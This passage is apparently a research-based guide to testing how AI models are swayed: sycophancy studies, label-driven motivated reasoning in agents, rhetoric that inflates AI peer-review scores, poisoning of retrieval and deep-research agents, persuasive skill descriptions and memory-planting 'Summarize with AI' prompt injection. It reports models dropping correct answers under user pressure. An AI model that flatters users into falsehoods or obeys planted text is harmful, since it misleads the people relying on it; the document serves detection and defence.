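The "we" result is probably not all sycophancy. The user tells the model what "we" think and then asks it to repeat that, so X is arguably the right reply. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may turn the task into continuing a scenario. Their results support this explanation. They also tried "We think the answer is X" followed by an ordinary "What do you think the answer is?", and that version lowered accuracy by at most 0.16, the largest fall for any other wording. So at least 0.13 of the fall in the "we" result depended on asking what "we" think.

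Users' claims about their expertise hardly affected accuracy, which differed by at most 0.02 among users who called themselves experts in the subject, experts in something else or non-experts. Telling the model that the user would evaluate its response, or asking it not to disappoint with a wrong answer, made just as little difference. The user's opinion still shifted the answers in all these cases. It had less influence when users said they weren't very sure. Opinions attributed to ChatGPT also had less influence than those attributed to most other outside sources.

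### Flip rates

Seo and colleagues replace the single flip rate with four rates, each based on whether the model's baseline answer was right and whether the user's suggestion was right. The table defines each rate and illustrates it with invented counts for a model that gets 700 of 1,000 questions right at baseline. The last column gives the study's own averages over nine subjects.

| Flip rate | Baseline answer | User suggests | Answer becomes | Invented count | Invented rate | Average in the study |
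|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Right | A wrong answer | Wrong | 210 of 700 | 30% | 19.5% |
| Regression | Right | The right answer | Wrong | 28 of 700 | 4% | 4.5% |
| Correction | Wrong | The right answer | Right | 180 of 300 | 60% | 52.8% |
| Self-correction | Wrong | A wrong answer | Right | 30 of 300 | 10% | 9.6% |

The sycophancy rate is the number of correct answers lost divided by the number of answers that were correct at first, or 210/700 = 30%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions would give 21% and make a model look less sycophantic simply because it answered fewer questions correctly at first.

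Testers have to count the adoption of correct suggestions separately because it is usually good. The invented model loses 210 right answers to wrong suggestions and gains 180 from right ones, a total of 390 changes. Another model with the same baseline might lose only 90 and gain all 300, which is also 390 changes. A combined count would rate the two as equally sycophantic, although the second model is far more useful.

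Testers need to measure how often a model gives up right answers as well as how often it corrects wrong ones, to see whether it can tell good suggestions from bad. A model that repeats whatever the user suggests will have a perfect correction rate, but it will also lose all its right answers when the user is wrong. On the easiest geography questions, the models adopted the right suggestion 64% of the time when they had been wrong, and gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion only 11% of the time. On the hardest ones, where users are most likely to need help, both rates were 43%.

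Larger models lost fewer right answers, although most of the improvement came below about 10 billion parameters. They weren't reliably better at finding the right answer when both they and the user had been wrong. On the hardest questions, opinions also slightly raised the probability that models assigned to their own answers. Wrong opinions did so almost as much as right ones, which can lead to false confidence.

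Some of the lost answers may not be real errors. One of the questions most vulnerable to wrong suggestions was what sort of creature a water moccasin is, where 84% of the answers given under such suggestions changed from right to wrong. Seo and colleagues note that for questions like this, the supposedly wrong suggestion was sometimes a broader or narrower category, such as "reptile" or "viper" for a snake. A water moccasin is all three. The prompt also required a word or phrase with no explanation, so a model couldn't say that both labels fit. Testers should therefore check by hand that the suggestions they treat as wrong are wrong.

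### Orders, insults and denial

In January 2026, an earlier study had reported strong effects from social pressure. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, tested four kinds of pressure on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese:

- directive control, which orders the model to obey;
- personal derogation, which mildly insults its competence;
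- conditional approval, which makes the user's trust depend on getting the preferred answer;
- reality denial, which tells the model to accept the user's account and leave out facts that contradict it.

The researchers switched each of the four kinds of pressure on and off in every combination, under two system prompts. One told the model to put truth first, and the other told it to put pleasing the user first. This factorial design has 2 × 2⁴ = 32 versions of each test prompt, and it lets the researchers estimate the effect of each kind of pressure while the others vary. They measured accuracy and how often a model gave way to a wrong answer the user had suggested.

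The system prompt that put pleasing the user first lowered accuracy in all six models. Reality denial had the largest effect of the four kinds of pressure, but it varied greatly between models. An and colleagues report effects as coefficients, *β*, on the logarithm of the odds. They coded each factor as −1 when off and +1 when on, so switching it on changes the odds of a right answer as follows:

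*New odds = old odds × e^(2β)*

For GPT-5, *β* for reality denial was −1.80, which divides the odds of a correct answer by about 36. An effect of that size would lower accuracy from 90% to about 20%. The coefficient for Qwen3-32B was −0.51, which would lower accuracy from 90% to about 77%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max showed no clear change.

Some of the pressure improved accuracy. Ordering Gemini 2.5 Pro to obey more than doubled its odds of a right answer, and mild insults raised Qwen3-Max's odds by about half. An and colleagues suggest that firm orders may make some models follow the task and answer format more closely.

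Format may also explain part of GPT-5's sharp drop in accuracy. The study counts a reply as wrong if it contains no valid option, so a model that objected to the user's demand, or asked which answer the user preferred, would be marked wrong without endorsing anything false. But according to a model judge, GPT-5 also became much more likely to give in to the user's wrong suggestion, so format can't explain the whole drop.

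#### Whether the two studies conflict

An and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are sometimes more susceptible to pressure, while Seo and colleagues found that larger models resist wrong opinions better and that pressure has little effect. These findings conflict much less than they seem to, mainly because the two teams used different kinds of pressure. In Seo and colleagues' study, the user asks the model not to disappoint with a wrong answer, which encourages accuracy, while in An and colleagues' study, the user threatens to think less of the model unless it gives the preferred answer, which encourages agreement. Reality denial goes further by openly telling the model to leave out contrary facts. A model that obeys may be following instructions too faithfully rather than trying to please.

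"Larger" and "more advanced" also mean different things. Seo and colleagues compared sizes among models with public parameters, while the striking January result came from one commercial model, GPT-5. Among the three open Qwen3 models in the January study, the smallest lost the most accuracy under reality denial, which fits the later finding about size. The other two commercial models were barely affected, so GPT-5 would be the only evidence for a general claim that advanced models are easier to pressure. Testers should therefore try several kinds of pressure on the model they care about rather than assume that a newer or larger one is safer.

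### Objecting after the answer

Disagreeing with a model's answer can also change it. UNESCO and University College London tested this in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, presented at the COP31 climate conference on 16 November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers took questions that 15 models had answered correctly and challenged the answers, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and then with made-up evidence. Every model backed down on some answers, and some endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

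Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. For example, if 33 of 100 correct answers change in the end, about 26 change at the first objection and the other 74 do not. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, misreports the eight in ten as the share of systems that changed their responses under mild disagreement or made-up claims.

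The order of the challenges also limits what the figure can show. Simple disagreement came first, so it had already changed the least stable answers before the researchers tried claimed expertise or false evidence. To compare the three, a tester would have to use each one alone in a fresh conversation. The researchers challenged only correct answers, so the test can't show whether the models would also have dropped wrong answers when a user objected. A model that reconsiders every answer scores badly on this test, though it might correct many of its mistakes in ordinary use.

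Even so, a loss of more than 30 points is much larger than the effect of the stated beliefs in Adas and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that objecting to an answer suggests it is wrong, while mentioning a belief beforehand does not. The climate researchers also pressed the model over several messages, and their questions were probably harder than ones such as whether gravity makes things fall.

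### The same data under different names

The subject a user names can change an answer even if the user expresses no opinion. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (August 2026), Yang gave four AI agents identical numbers under different labels and let them write code and choose their own methods. In the medical task, each agent analysed 20,000 artificial patient records and decided whether an exposure, labelled "COVID-19 vaccination", "exposure X" or "alcohol use", caused throat cancer. The study's 1,800 runs also included similar tasks on election fraud and the chances of a military attack succeeding.

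Yang had first asked each agent which claims were more likely. All four answered that alcohol was a much more likely cause of throat cancer than vaccination. The records contained a real harmful effect under every label, but three of the agents generally found it when the label was alcohol and missed it when the label was vaccination. The fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its yes-or-no conclusions with the label only in the election task.

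The agents' choice of method accounts for much of the difference. The records included follow-up visits and medication use, which came after the exposure. Adjusting for them is a mistake here because it hides part of the harm. Yang also built a second set of records in which the exposure has no effect, and there the same mistake makes it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent based its final answer on the flawed analysis.

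| Agent | Real harm, alcohol label | Real harm, vaccine label | No harm, alcohol label | No harm, vaccine label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM and Gemini made the mistake more often for vaccines than for alcohol when it hid a harm, and less often when it created the appearance of one. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, in which an analyst picks evidence to protect a conclusion. The evidence is strongest for GLM, since Gemini's percentages come from only a few runs. Claude's results fit this explanation less well, because they show a large difference in one set of records and none in the other.

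Whether the label should matter depends on what the user wants. "Vaccination" and "alcohol" are different things, and a careful scientist would also demand stronger evidence for the more surprising claim. But a user who asks what a dataset shows usually wants the same analysis whatever the columns are called. A tester can check whether the label changes the analysis by rerunning it with a neutral one such as "exposure X".

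Clearer instructions reduced the gap for GLM. In the original task, it found harm in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccine runs, a gap of 88 points. The gap fell to 72 points when Yang specified that the question was about the total effect of the exposure, and to 54 when Yang also pointed out which measurements came after the exposure.

### Existing policies and new ones

A chatbot's advice on a policy can also depend on whether the user presents the policy as new or already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause, but when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks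 about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and ran each one at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 responses, which another model sorted. The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. ScholarPeer reports that the odds were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the higher figure probably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios. The difference of 36 percentage points is easier to interpret than either odds ratio.

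Part of this gap may be reasonable. An existing policy has usually survived some scrutiny, and repealing it has drawbacks of its own, so whether a policy is already in place is relevant. A simpler possible explanation for the turbine example is that the chatbot tends to say no to any proposed action, since it said no to both introducing the pause and repealing it. If the other scenarios have the same form, reversing the question would distinguish this tendency from a preference for existing policies. The staffer could ask whether to keep the pause instead of whether to repeal it. A chatbot that merely tends to say no would then advise ending the policy.

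## Testing how text written by others shifts the answer

Models also read web pages, product descriptions and scientific papers, which are usually worded to make a good impression. A tester can check whether this wording sways a model by changing how a document presents its facts, without changing the facts themselves, and comparing the model's judgements of the versions.

### Rewriting a document in two directions

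The test relies on content-preserving rewrites, which are new versions of a text that keep its facts and change only their presentation. It has five steps:

1. Rewrite the document twice, once to make it more assertive and once to make it more cautious.
2. Check the facts in both rewrites against the original, and repair or discard any rewrite that changed them.
3. Keep the original as a control.
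4. Have the model judge all three versions in fresh conversations, under the same instructions and without learning which version it has.
5. Compare the judgements of the same document, then average the differences over many documents.

Strong papers often have more confident prose than weak ones. So if a model scores confident papers higher, comparing different documents can't show whether it is responding to the science or to the prose.

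The scores give two measures:

*Rewrite effect = score of the rewrite − score of the original*

*Directional contrast = score of the assertive rewrite − score of the cautious rewrite*

A tester needs both bolder and more cautious versions of a text, because rewriting can itself change the score, whichever way the claims are changed. In one test of AI peer review, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the original papers an average of 5.20 out of 10, versions with bolder claims 5.05, and versions with more cautious claims 4.73. A tester who had only the bolder versions would have concluded that confidence hurts a paper. Comparing the two rewrites shows that the model scored the bolder versions 0.32 points higher than the cautious ones, although it scored both below the originals.

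### Rhetoric in AI peer review

Those scores come from *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* by Li, Wang and colleagues, published in August 2026. The researchers took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, choosing 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, and removed anything that identified the authors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then each rewrote every paper in two opposite directions along each of six dimensions of rhetoric, producing 2,880 rewrites. Another 1,200 rewrites combined all six dimensions or repeated the process, for a total of 4,200 manuscripts including the originals.

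Five models reviewed the manuscripts under a standard and a strict set of instructions and produced 42,396 valid reviews. Each review gave an overall rating of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. The table shows the average change from the original paper's rating, across all reviewers, rewriters and instructions.

| Dimension | Favourable direction | Change | Opposite direction | Change | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
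| Evidence framing | Stresses the reported comparisons | +0.289 | Plays down the advantage | −0.303 | 0.592 |
| Novelty | Bolder claims | +0.187 | More cautious claims | −0.353 | 0.540 |
| Scope | Broader, within what the study supports | +0.136 | Limited to the tested settings | −0.289 | 0.425 |
| Contributions | Listed up front | +0.192 | Blended into the text | +0.049 | 0.143 |
| Technical language | More formal | +0.142 | Plainer | +0.034 | 0.108 |
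| Vocabulary and syntax | More complex | +0.017 | Simpler | +0.006 | 0.011 |

Ratings move in steps, so an average gain of 0.289 is equivalent to about one paper in seven moving up two points, for example from 6 to 8. Emphatic evidence framing raised the average rating by 0.93 in the most responsive combination of rewriter, reviewer and instructions. It also made a rating of 6 or more, just above the acceptance threshold, 13 percentage points more likely than cautious framing did.

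Cautious claims about novelty lowered papers' scores more than bold claims raised them, and the same was true of claims about scope. An AI reviewer may therefore mark authors down for hedging when their evidence calls for it.

The last row is a rough control for the effect of rewriting itself. The rewriters changed the prose in every major section, yet complex and simple vocabulary led to almost the same ratings. The larger effects therefore probably come from how strongly a paper states its claims and results, rather than from new wording alone.

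Some of the gain from evidence framing may be deserved. The rewriter was told to present results more favourably and to make clear which method the authors had compared with which baseline, and a good reviewer should reward that clarity. But if clarity were the main reason for the gain, the presentation rating should have changed most. Instead, the contrasts for evidence and novelty were larger in the soundness and contribution ratings, which are supposed to measure the science.

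The choice of reviewer affected the scores much more than emphatic prose did. Under the standard instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave the original papers an average of 7.7, while Sonnet 5 gave them 5.2.

#### How well the facts survived

Li and colleagues told the rewriters to preserve methods, reported values, comparisons and findings. But their automatic check covered only structural elements, such as citations, links, equations and code. It did not compare the numbers in the tables or the claims in the text, so only the instructions protected those facts from being changed.

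Some of the instructions could also change the content, because the cautious versions had to add context around comparisons and state the limits of claims. A sentence such as "we tested this only on English text" sounds modest, but it may also give the reviewer details that the original left vague. Part of the 0.353-point drop for cautious novelty claims could therefore be a response to new information rather than to tone.

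Small errors are also likely. Models sometimes altered facts even in the short passages that Modzelewski and colleagues had them rewrite, and a full paper gives them many more chances to do so. To reduce the risk that such errors affect the result, a tester can use a program to compare every number in the two versions, check a list of atomic facts by hand in a sample of pairs, and recalculate the contrast using only the pairs that pass.

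#### Why low scores rose and high scores fell

The effect of a rewrite depended heavily on the rating the same AI reviewer had given the original. Under the standard instructions, emphatic evidence framing raised ratings by an average of 1.05 points for papers that started at 3 or below, and lowered them by an average of 0.19 for papers that started at 8 or above. These averages alone are not enough to conclude that rhetoric helps weak papers and harms strong ones.

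Regression to the mean could produce much of this pattern even if the rhetoric had no effect, because extreme first scores are partly due to chance, which does not carry over to the next review. Suppose a model reviews one unchanged paper many times and gives it 5 in a quarter of the reviews, 6 in half and 8 in the remaining quarter. The average is 6.25. If a tester looks only at cases where the first review gave an 8, the second review will average 6.25, which is 1.75 points lower. If the first review gave a 5, the second will average 1.25 points higher.

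Li and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean and the limits of the scale may explain part of the pattern, and their data suggest that they explain a large part. Among papers that GPT-5.5 had first rated 3 or lower, scores rose by 0.58 points when GPT-5.5 rewrote the papers with bolder novelty claims and by 0.50 when it rewrote them with more cautious ones. Opposite changes in rhetoric should not raise scores by nearly the same amount, but similar rises would be expected if a noisy reviewer simply scored the same papers again.

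Sorting the papers by their human ratings gives another check, because those ratings are independent of chance variation in the AI's first review. The table shows the average effect of rewriting a paper in all six favourable directions at once.

| Original rating | Papers sorted by the AI reviewer's rating | Papers sorted by human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +1.42 | +0.28 |
| 4–5 | +0.51 | +0.23 |
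| 6–7 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| 8–10 | −0.88 | +0.20 (fewer than five papers) |

The steep slope almost disappears in the last column, as expected from regression to the mean. The scale's upper limit probably also contributes, because every paper in the AI reviewers' top group had started at 8 and the instructions reserved a 10 for rare, exceptional work. These ratings therefore had much more room to fall than to rise.

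Reviewing the unchanged originals again would settle the question directly by showing how far their scores drift. Li and colleagues had GPT-5 mini review the same files three times, but they used the repeats to check the average effects, which changed by less than 0.1 points. This problem doesn't affect those averages, because they include every paper, whatever its first score, and the contrast compares two rewrites of the same original.

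#### Asking for a stricter review

The strict instructions required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. They lowered the average rating of the rewritten papers by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, but did not consistently change how much the rhetoric affected the ratings.

The average rewrite effect was close to zero under both sets of instructions (0.003 and 0.020), but favourable and unfavourable rewrites cancel out in that average, so the contrasts are more informative. The judges still responded to presentation when the strict instructions told them to ignore it. The contrast for evidence framing grew from 0.46 to 0.72 and the one for novelty from 0.47 to 0.61, while the one for scope hardly changed. The increases may have occurred because strict reviews left scores more room to rise. Under the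 standard instructions, Gemini had already given 104 of the 120 originals an 8.

#### Rewriting more, and testing more cheaply

Applying all six favourable changes together helped only when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting. Its rewrites gained 0.29 points under the standard instructions and 0.46 under the strict ones, while GPT-5.5's gained less than 0.05. A second pass by Opus raised the gains to 0.41 and 0.62, and a third added little. Showing the rewriter a review of its draft worked no better than asking for a second pass.

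The reviewers also disagreed about which papers had benefited, with correlations close to zero between their score changes for individual papers. A before-and-after comparison of one paper is therefore almost uninformative, and a useful test needs many documents. These experiments cost about $29,000 in model fees, more than two-thirds of it for rewriting, but a test with one reviewer and one dimension would cost a small fraction of that.

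A tester should also check how a real fault affects the judge's score. Li and colleagues cite work by Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych, who broke the connection between papers' results and their claims to test whether automatic reviewers would detect it. If deleting a key result lowers a score less than cautious wording does, the judge's weak response to missing evidence is a more serious problem than its preference for certain wording.

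### Descriptions of agent tools

Similar tests apply when an AI agent chooses between options instead of scoring them. Agents can load "skills", packages of instructions and files for tasks such as handling email, and they choose among them partly by reading a short description written by each skill's author. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, took 100 skills from a public registry and made four variants of each by adding one sentence to the description and changing nothing else. The added sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, urged the agent to use it, presented it as recently maintained, or vouched for its security.

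An agent then chose between the original and a variant for a realistic task. In 2,000 trials with each of four models, including GPT-5, the agent picked the variant 77.6% of the time on average. Exaggeration and urging had the strongest effects.

This test adds text to the descriptions rather than only rewording them. A claim of recent maintenance, if true, is a reason to prefer a tool, and an agent choosing between two otherwise identical tools has no other basis for its choice. The 77.6% result therefore shows that descriptions can break a tie, but not that they can make an agent choose a worse tool. An experimenter could test that by giving the boastful description to a worse tool. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length to some descriptions would show how much of the preference is for longer text.

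### Opinions shifted through retrieved text

When a service answers from retrieved text, an outsider may be able to influence many answers with a few documents. Gong, Chen and colleagues tested this in *DiscourseFlip* (June 2026), using 40 controversial or much-discussed topics and 5,843 questions about related subjects. They aimed to influence answers about these related subjects rather than the obvious question. For example, when the topic was whether there is an AI bubble in the stock market, they targeted questions about Microsoft stock or the dot-com bubble. For each topic, they added up to ten persuasive documents to a collection of ordinary web pages. A separate model scored whether each answer opposed, supported or stayed neutral on the topic.

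The results depended on the retriever, the software that selects documents for the model to read. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with two of the three retrievers tested.

| Retriever | Intended direction | Questions for which the model received a planted document | Answers that moved in the intended direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | Support | 44% | 27% |
| BGE | Oppose | 39% | 33% |
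| Qwen-Embedding | Support | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen-Embedding | Oppose | 13% | 14% |

Some of this movement would have happened without the planted documents. With the Qwen retriever, text from two older methods reached the model for less than 1.5% of questions, yet 4% to 5% of answers still moved in the intended direction. Subtracting this background movement leaves an effect of roughly 8 or 9 points with Qwen and a much larger one with BGE.

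Both answering models were small, with 8 billion parameters. The study also cites "abliterated" versions of them, which had been edited to remove their tendency to refuse requests. Larger commercial models might weigh sources more carefully, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for popular services.

In a small experiment with 81 students, about half of those who questioned the manipulated system moved toward the intended opinion, both on Joe Biden and on LeBron James. Another group judged whether the system's answers showed signs of manipulation. Gong and colleagues call the attack well hidden because few of these students identified its target, although 74% suspected some manipulation in the answers about Biden and 48% in those about James. Those who were suspicious often named the wrong target. No students judged answers from the clean system in the same way, so some of the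 suspicion may have come from being asked about manipulation.

### Short comments that reach AI search

An outsider may need only a short addition to an existing page, rather than a whole document. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that search the web and write a report with citations. For many common topics, such as investments, antivirus software and restaurants, these agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where the public can add text. Adding as few as 13 words to one such page could be enough. Agents retrieved the added text in 57% to 76% of runs on a topic and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports.

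According to Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit"), the Cornell researchers inserted the new text as the page passed from Reddit to the agent, so they posted nothing on the site. This is a good design because it exposes no member of the public to the planted text and leaves the rest of the page as a control. However, it doesn't test whether a moderator would have deleted the comment. In one trial, the researchers added a short plug for a restaurant to a discussion of food near Austin, and the model recommended that restaurant. In another, the model included an invented dating app in its answer.

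Antipov also reports that user-written sites appeared in about half the queries and accounted for nearly a quarter of all links. The researchers attribute this to models often rating a passage by how closely it matches the question rather than by how reliable its source is. A brief comment that echoes a common question can therefore count as much as a careful review.

Inventing an app introduces a new, false claim, which goes beyond steering. A tester studying steering should instead make an existing comment about a real restaurant more or less enthusiastic, without adding claims. The tester should also count citations and recommendations separately, because a report can cite a comment to cast doubt on it.

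### Suggested prompts with altered synonyms

The prompt a user sends can itself be written by someone else, since many services suggest prompts and some websites publish collections of them. In *LLM Whisperer* (2025, first posted in 2024), Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues tested whether someone who supplies prompts could make the answers favour a brand, party or country by replacing a few words with synonyms. They altered 524 prompts and collected 1,000 responses to each version from six open models of up to 8 billion parameters.

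Across thousands of combinations of prompt, name and model, the largest effect of swapping synonyms was to make a model 78.3 percentage points more likely to mention the chosen name early in its response. The average gain was between 0.26 and 2.05 points, depending on the model and the type of name, even after the researchers left out names that a model mentioned almost never or more than half the time. The maximum is relevant to deliberate manipulation, because an attacker can pick the best prompt, but the average is a better guide to the effect of an innocent change of synonym.

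Some swaps also changed the meaning slightly. When a prompt about games consoles asked for "dissimilar" instead of "diverse" gaming options, Llama 3 became 55.9 points more likely to mention Xbox in a long response. Still, people didn't notice most of the changes. Lin and colleagues showed 845 people either an original or an altered prompt with a response to it, using six pairs with especially large gains. Their ratings of the two versions were equivalent in 42 of 48 comparisons on matters such as clarity and satisfaction. For five of the six products, people found the chosen brand more prominent with the altered prompt.

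These models are now old, so the numbers may not apply to current ones. The later test by Saha and colleagues suggests that newer models still respond to small changes in text, since GPT-5 also preferred the altered descriptions. But that test added whole sentences, so it cannot show whether swapping a synonym still has much effect.

### Style is not an instruction

Unlike prompt injection, persuasive style contains no command, so filters that look for commands don't apply to it. Neither does a rule that the model should obey only the user and the operator.

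But the experiments above involve more than style. The table separates four ways an outsider could change a web page about the imaginary relapse trial.

| Change | Example | Would a filter for commands catch it? | Would a neutral rewrite of the page remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Calls the same two relapse rates "a clear win for patients" | No | Mostly |
| Selection of evidence | Cites three favourable trials and omits an unfavourable one | No | No |
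| New claim | Adds that one clinic gets the best results | No | No |
| Instruction | Contains a hidden line telling AI systems to recommend the treatment | Often | Usually |

Gong and colleagues provide some evidence for the last column. They had a model rewrite every retrieved document in neutral language before the answering model received it. This almost completely stopped an older attack that relied on planted instructions, but only slightly weakened DiscourseFlip and two other methods that relied on evidence and argument. Most of DiscourseFlip's effect therefore comes from what its documents argue rather than from their tone.

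Filters that look for unnatural text also missed the fluent, persuasive documents, which looked much like ordinary web pages, while the documents with planted instructions stood out statistically. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell likewise found that simple anomaly checks on the text an agent read and the reports it wrote did not reliably reveal the planted comments.

Style and instruction are sometimes hard to tell apart. "The industry-standard solution" is a description, but a tool description that urges an agent to choose the tool is close to a command, and Saha and colleagues' average includes both. A tester who finds a slanted answer can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time in the retrieved page, starting by removing any text addressed to the model. If the slant remains, the tester can neutralise the tone while keeping every claim, and then add the evidence that the page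 left out.

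## Finding steering in services people use

A biased answer from a live service doesn't prove that anyone manipulated it. The bias could also come from chance, the wording of the question, the model's own leaning, or a web with more pages on one side. Investigators usually can't see the system prompt or all the other input the service gives the model, but they can change one thing at a time and compare the answers.

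### Comparing accounts, routes and days

Suppose an office manager notices that an assistant keeps recommending one brand of payroll software. An investigator asks the manager's exact question 20 times in each of several set-ups, starting a new conversation each time. One set-up uses a clean account, which is new and has no memory, custom settings or past chats. Another uses the bare model, which developers reach through an API (application programming interface) without the app's system prompt. The last column of the table gives invented counts of how many answers out of 20 put the brand first.

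| Comparison | A difference points to | What else could cause it | Invented counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected account against clean account, in the app with search on | Memory, past chats or custom settings | The service may give the two accounts different model versions | 16 against 6 |
| Search on against search off, in the clean account | Retrieved text | The model may have chosen slanted search terms | 6 against 1 |
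| App against bare model, both without search | System prompt | A different model version, different settings or hidden filters | 1 against 1 |
| Affected account today against a week later | A change to the prompt, the model, the memory or the web | Chance | 16 against 15 |

If the account made no difference, a gap as large as 16 against 6 would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 such comparisons, so something in the affected account very probably favours the brand. The investigator looks through the account's saved memories, copies any suspicious entry, deletes it and asks again. If the count falls to about 6, that entry was the cause.

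The effect of search is less certain, because chance alone would produce a gap like 6 against 1 about 9% of the time. The app and the bare model gave the same result without search, so there is no evidence yet of a slanted system prompt. But an instruction to prefer certain websites would matter only with search on, so the investigator should also compare the app and the bare model with search on. If the bare model had put the brand first 16 times without search, the model itself would be the most likely source.

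#### Why the app and the bare model differ anyway

A gap between the app's answers and the bare model's is hard to interpret. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the app and the API between March and May 2026. They used new accounts, switched off memory and started each trial in a fresh browser profile. They sent the two copies of each prompt within seconds of each other, so that an update was unlikely to fall in between, and ran everything five times. They also turned off web search, except in Gemini, where they could only ask the model not to use it.

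Even so, the bare models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average across nine tests of general ability, social bias, sycophancy and factual knowledge. Neither adding system prompts that had circulated online nor changing the randomness and reasoning settings reliably closed the gap. Those prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Companies also don't generally disclose exactly which model version the app uses.

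A modest gap between the app's answers and the bare model's is normal and doesn't show that an operator has added a slant. An investigator can find out what is normal for a particular service by asking both of them control questions on subjects where nobody has a reason to interfere. If the app and the bare model differ as much about garden hoses as about payroll software, the gap on payroll software is weak evidence of steering.

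Investigators who can't send a service many questions sometimes build a copy of it from the bare model. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that a copy may be meaningless if its builder doesn't know the service's model and system prompt, and advises testing the copy against the real chatbot.

#### Who the model thinks is asking

A plain question from a clean account may not be a neutral test either. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans under the usual test prompts. When the prompt presented the user as conservative, this lean collapsed and in several cases reversed. Presenting the user as progressive changed almost nothing, which suggests that the models already answered the usual prompt as if a progressive had written it. Anyone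 investigating political slant should therefore repeat each question with users of different stated views. Otherwise they could mistake a model's adjustment to the presumed user for the effect of an operator's instruction.

#### Watching for changes over time

Operators can change a system prompt at any time, so a test run on one day may not reflect how the service behaves the next. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) shows that the system prompt of "Ask Grok", a function of the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, changed several times within one week. Users can't see such changes and may attribute the new behaviour to the model itself.

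*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test to detect changes in a service's answers. The investigator collects several answers to each question in a set, and later collects a second batch. A separate model converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program averages each batch and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the batches many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce batches at least as different as the real ones, the program reports a change.

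Kröger and Barkett tried this on system prompts they had changed themselves. In some, they gave the model a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention the belief. The test classified 98% to 100% of those cases correctly, although the questions were about politics in general. With a real Grok 4 system prompt, it detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 unchanged cases.

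The test has three weaknesses in daily use:

- It doesn't show what changed or why, so a new instruction about layout might set it off as easily as a political one.
- It can't detect a slant that was already there in the first batch.
- False alarms add up. At a 5% threshold, someone who checks ten topics every week for a year should expect about 26 by chance.

A new model version can also change the answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared what two releases of Grok, from February and July 2026, told users about abortion. The later release was more willing to answer conservatives, and its answers also differed in content, but the data couldn't show why. Investigators should record the model name the service displays each time they test.

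### Instructions planted in memory

In February 2026, Microsoft described a form of prompt injection it calls AI recommendation poisoning, in which outside companies try to steer an assistant's answers by adding notes to its memory. A web page or email offers a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that note, it could influence answers weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button.

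Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons help explain how the practice spread.

These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the note, or how much any answer changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours people had reported. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. To measure the effect, a tester would ask the same questions with the note in memory and again after deleting it. The tester would again need to count citations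 and recommendations separately, because a note about a "trusted source" could change only the citations.

#### What to look for

The main warning sign in an assistant's memory settings is an entry the user doesn't remember creating. It may describe a company or website as trusted, authoritative or the "go-to source" for a subject. In the most aggressive cases, it contains advertising copy, including product features.

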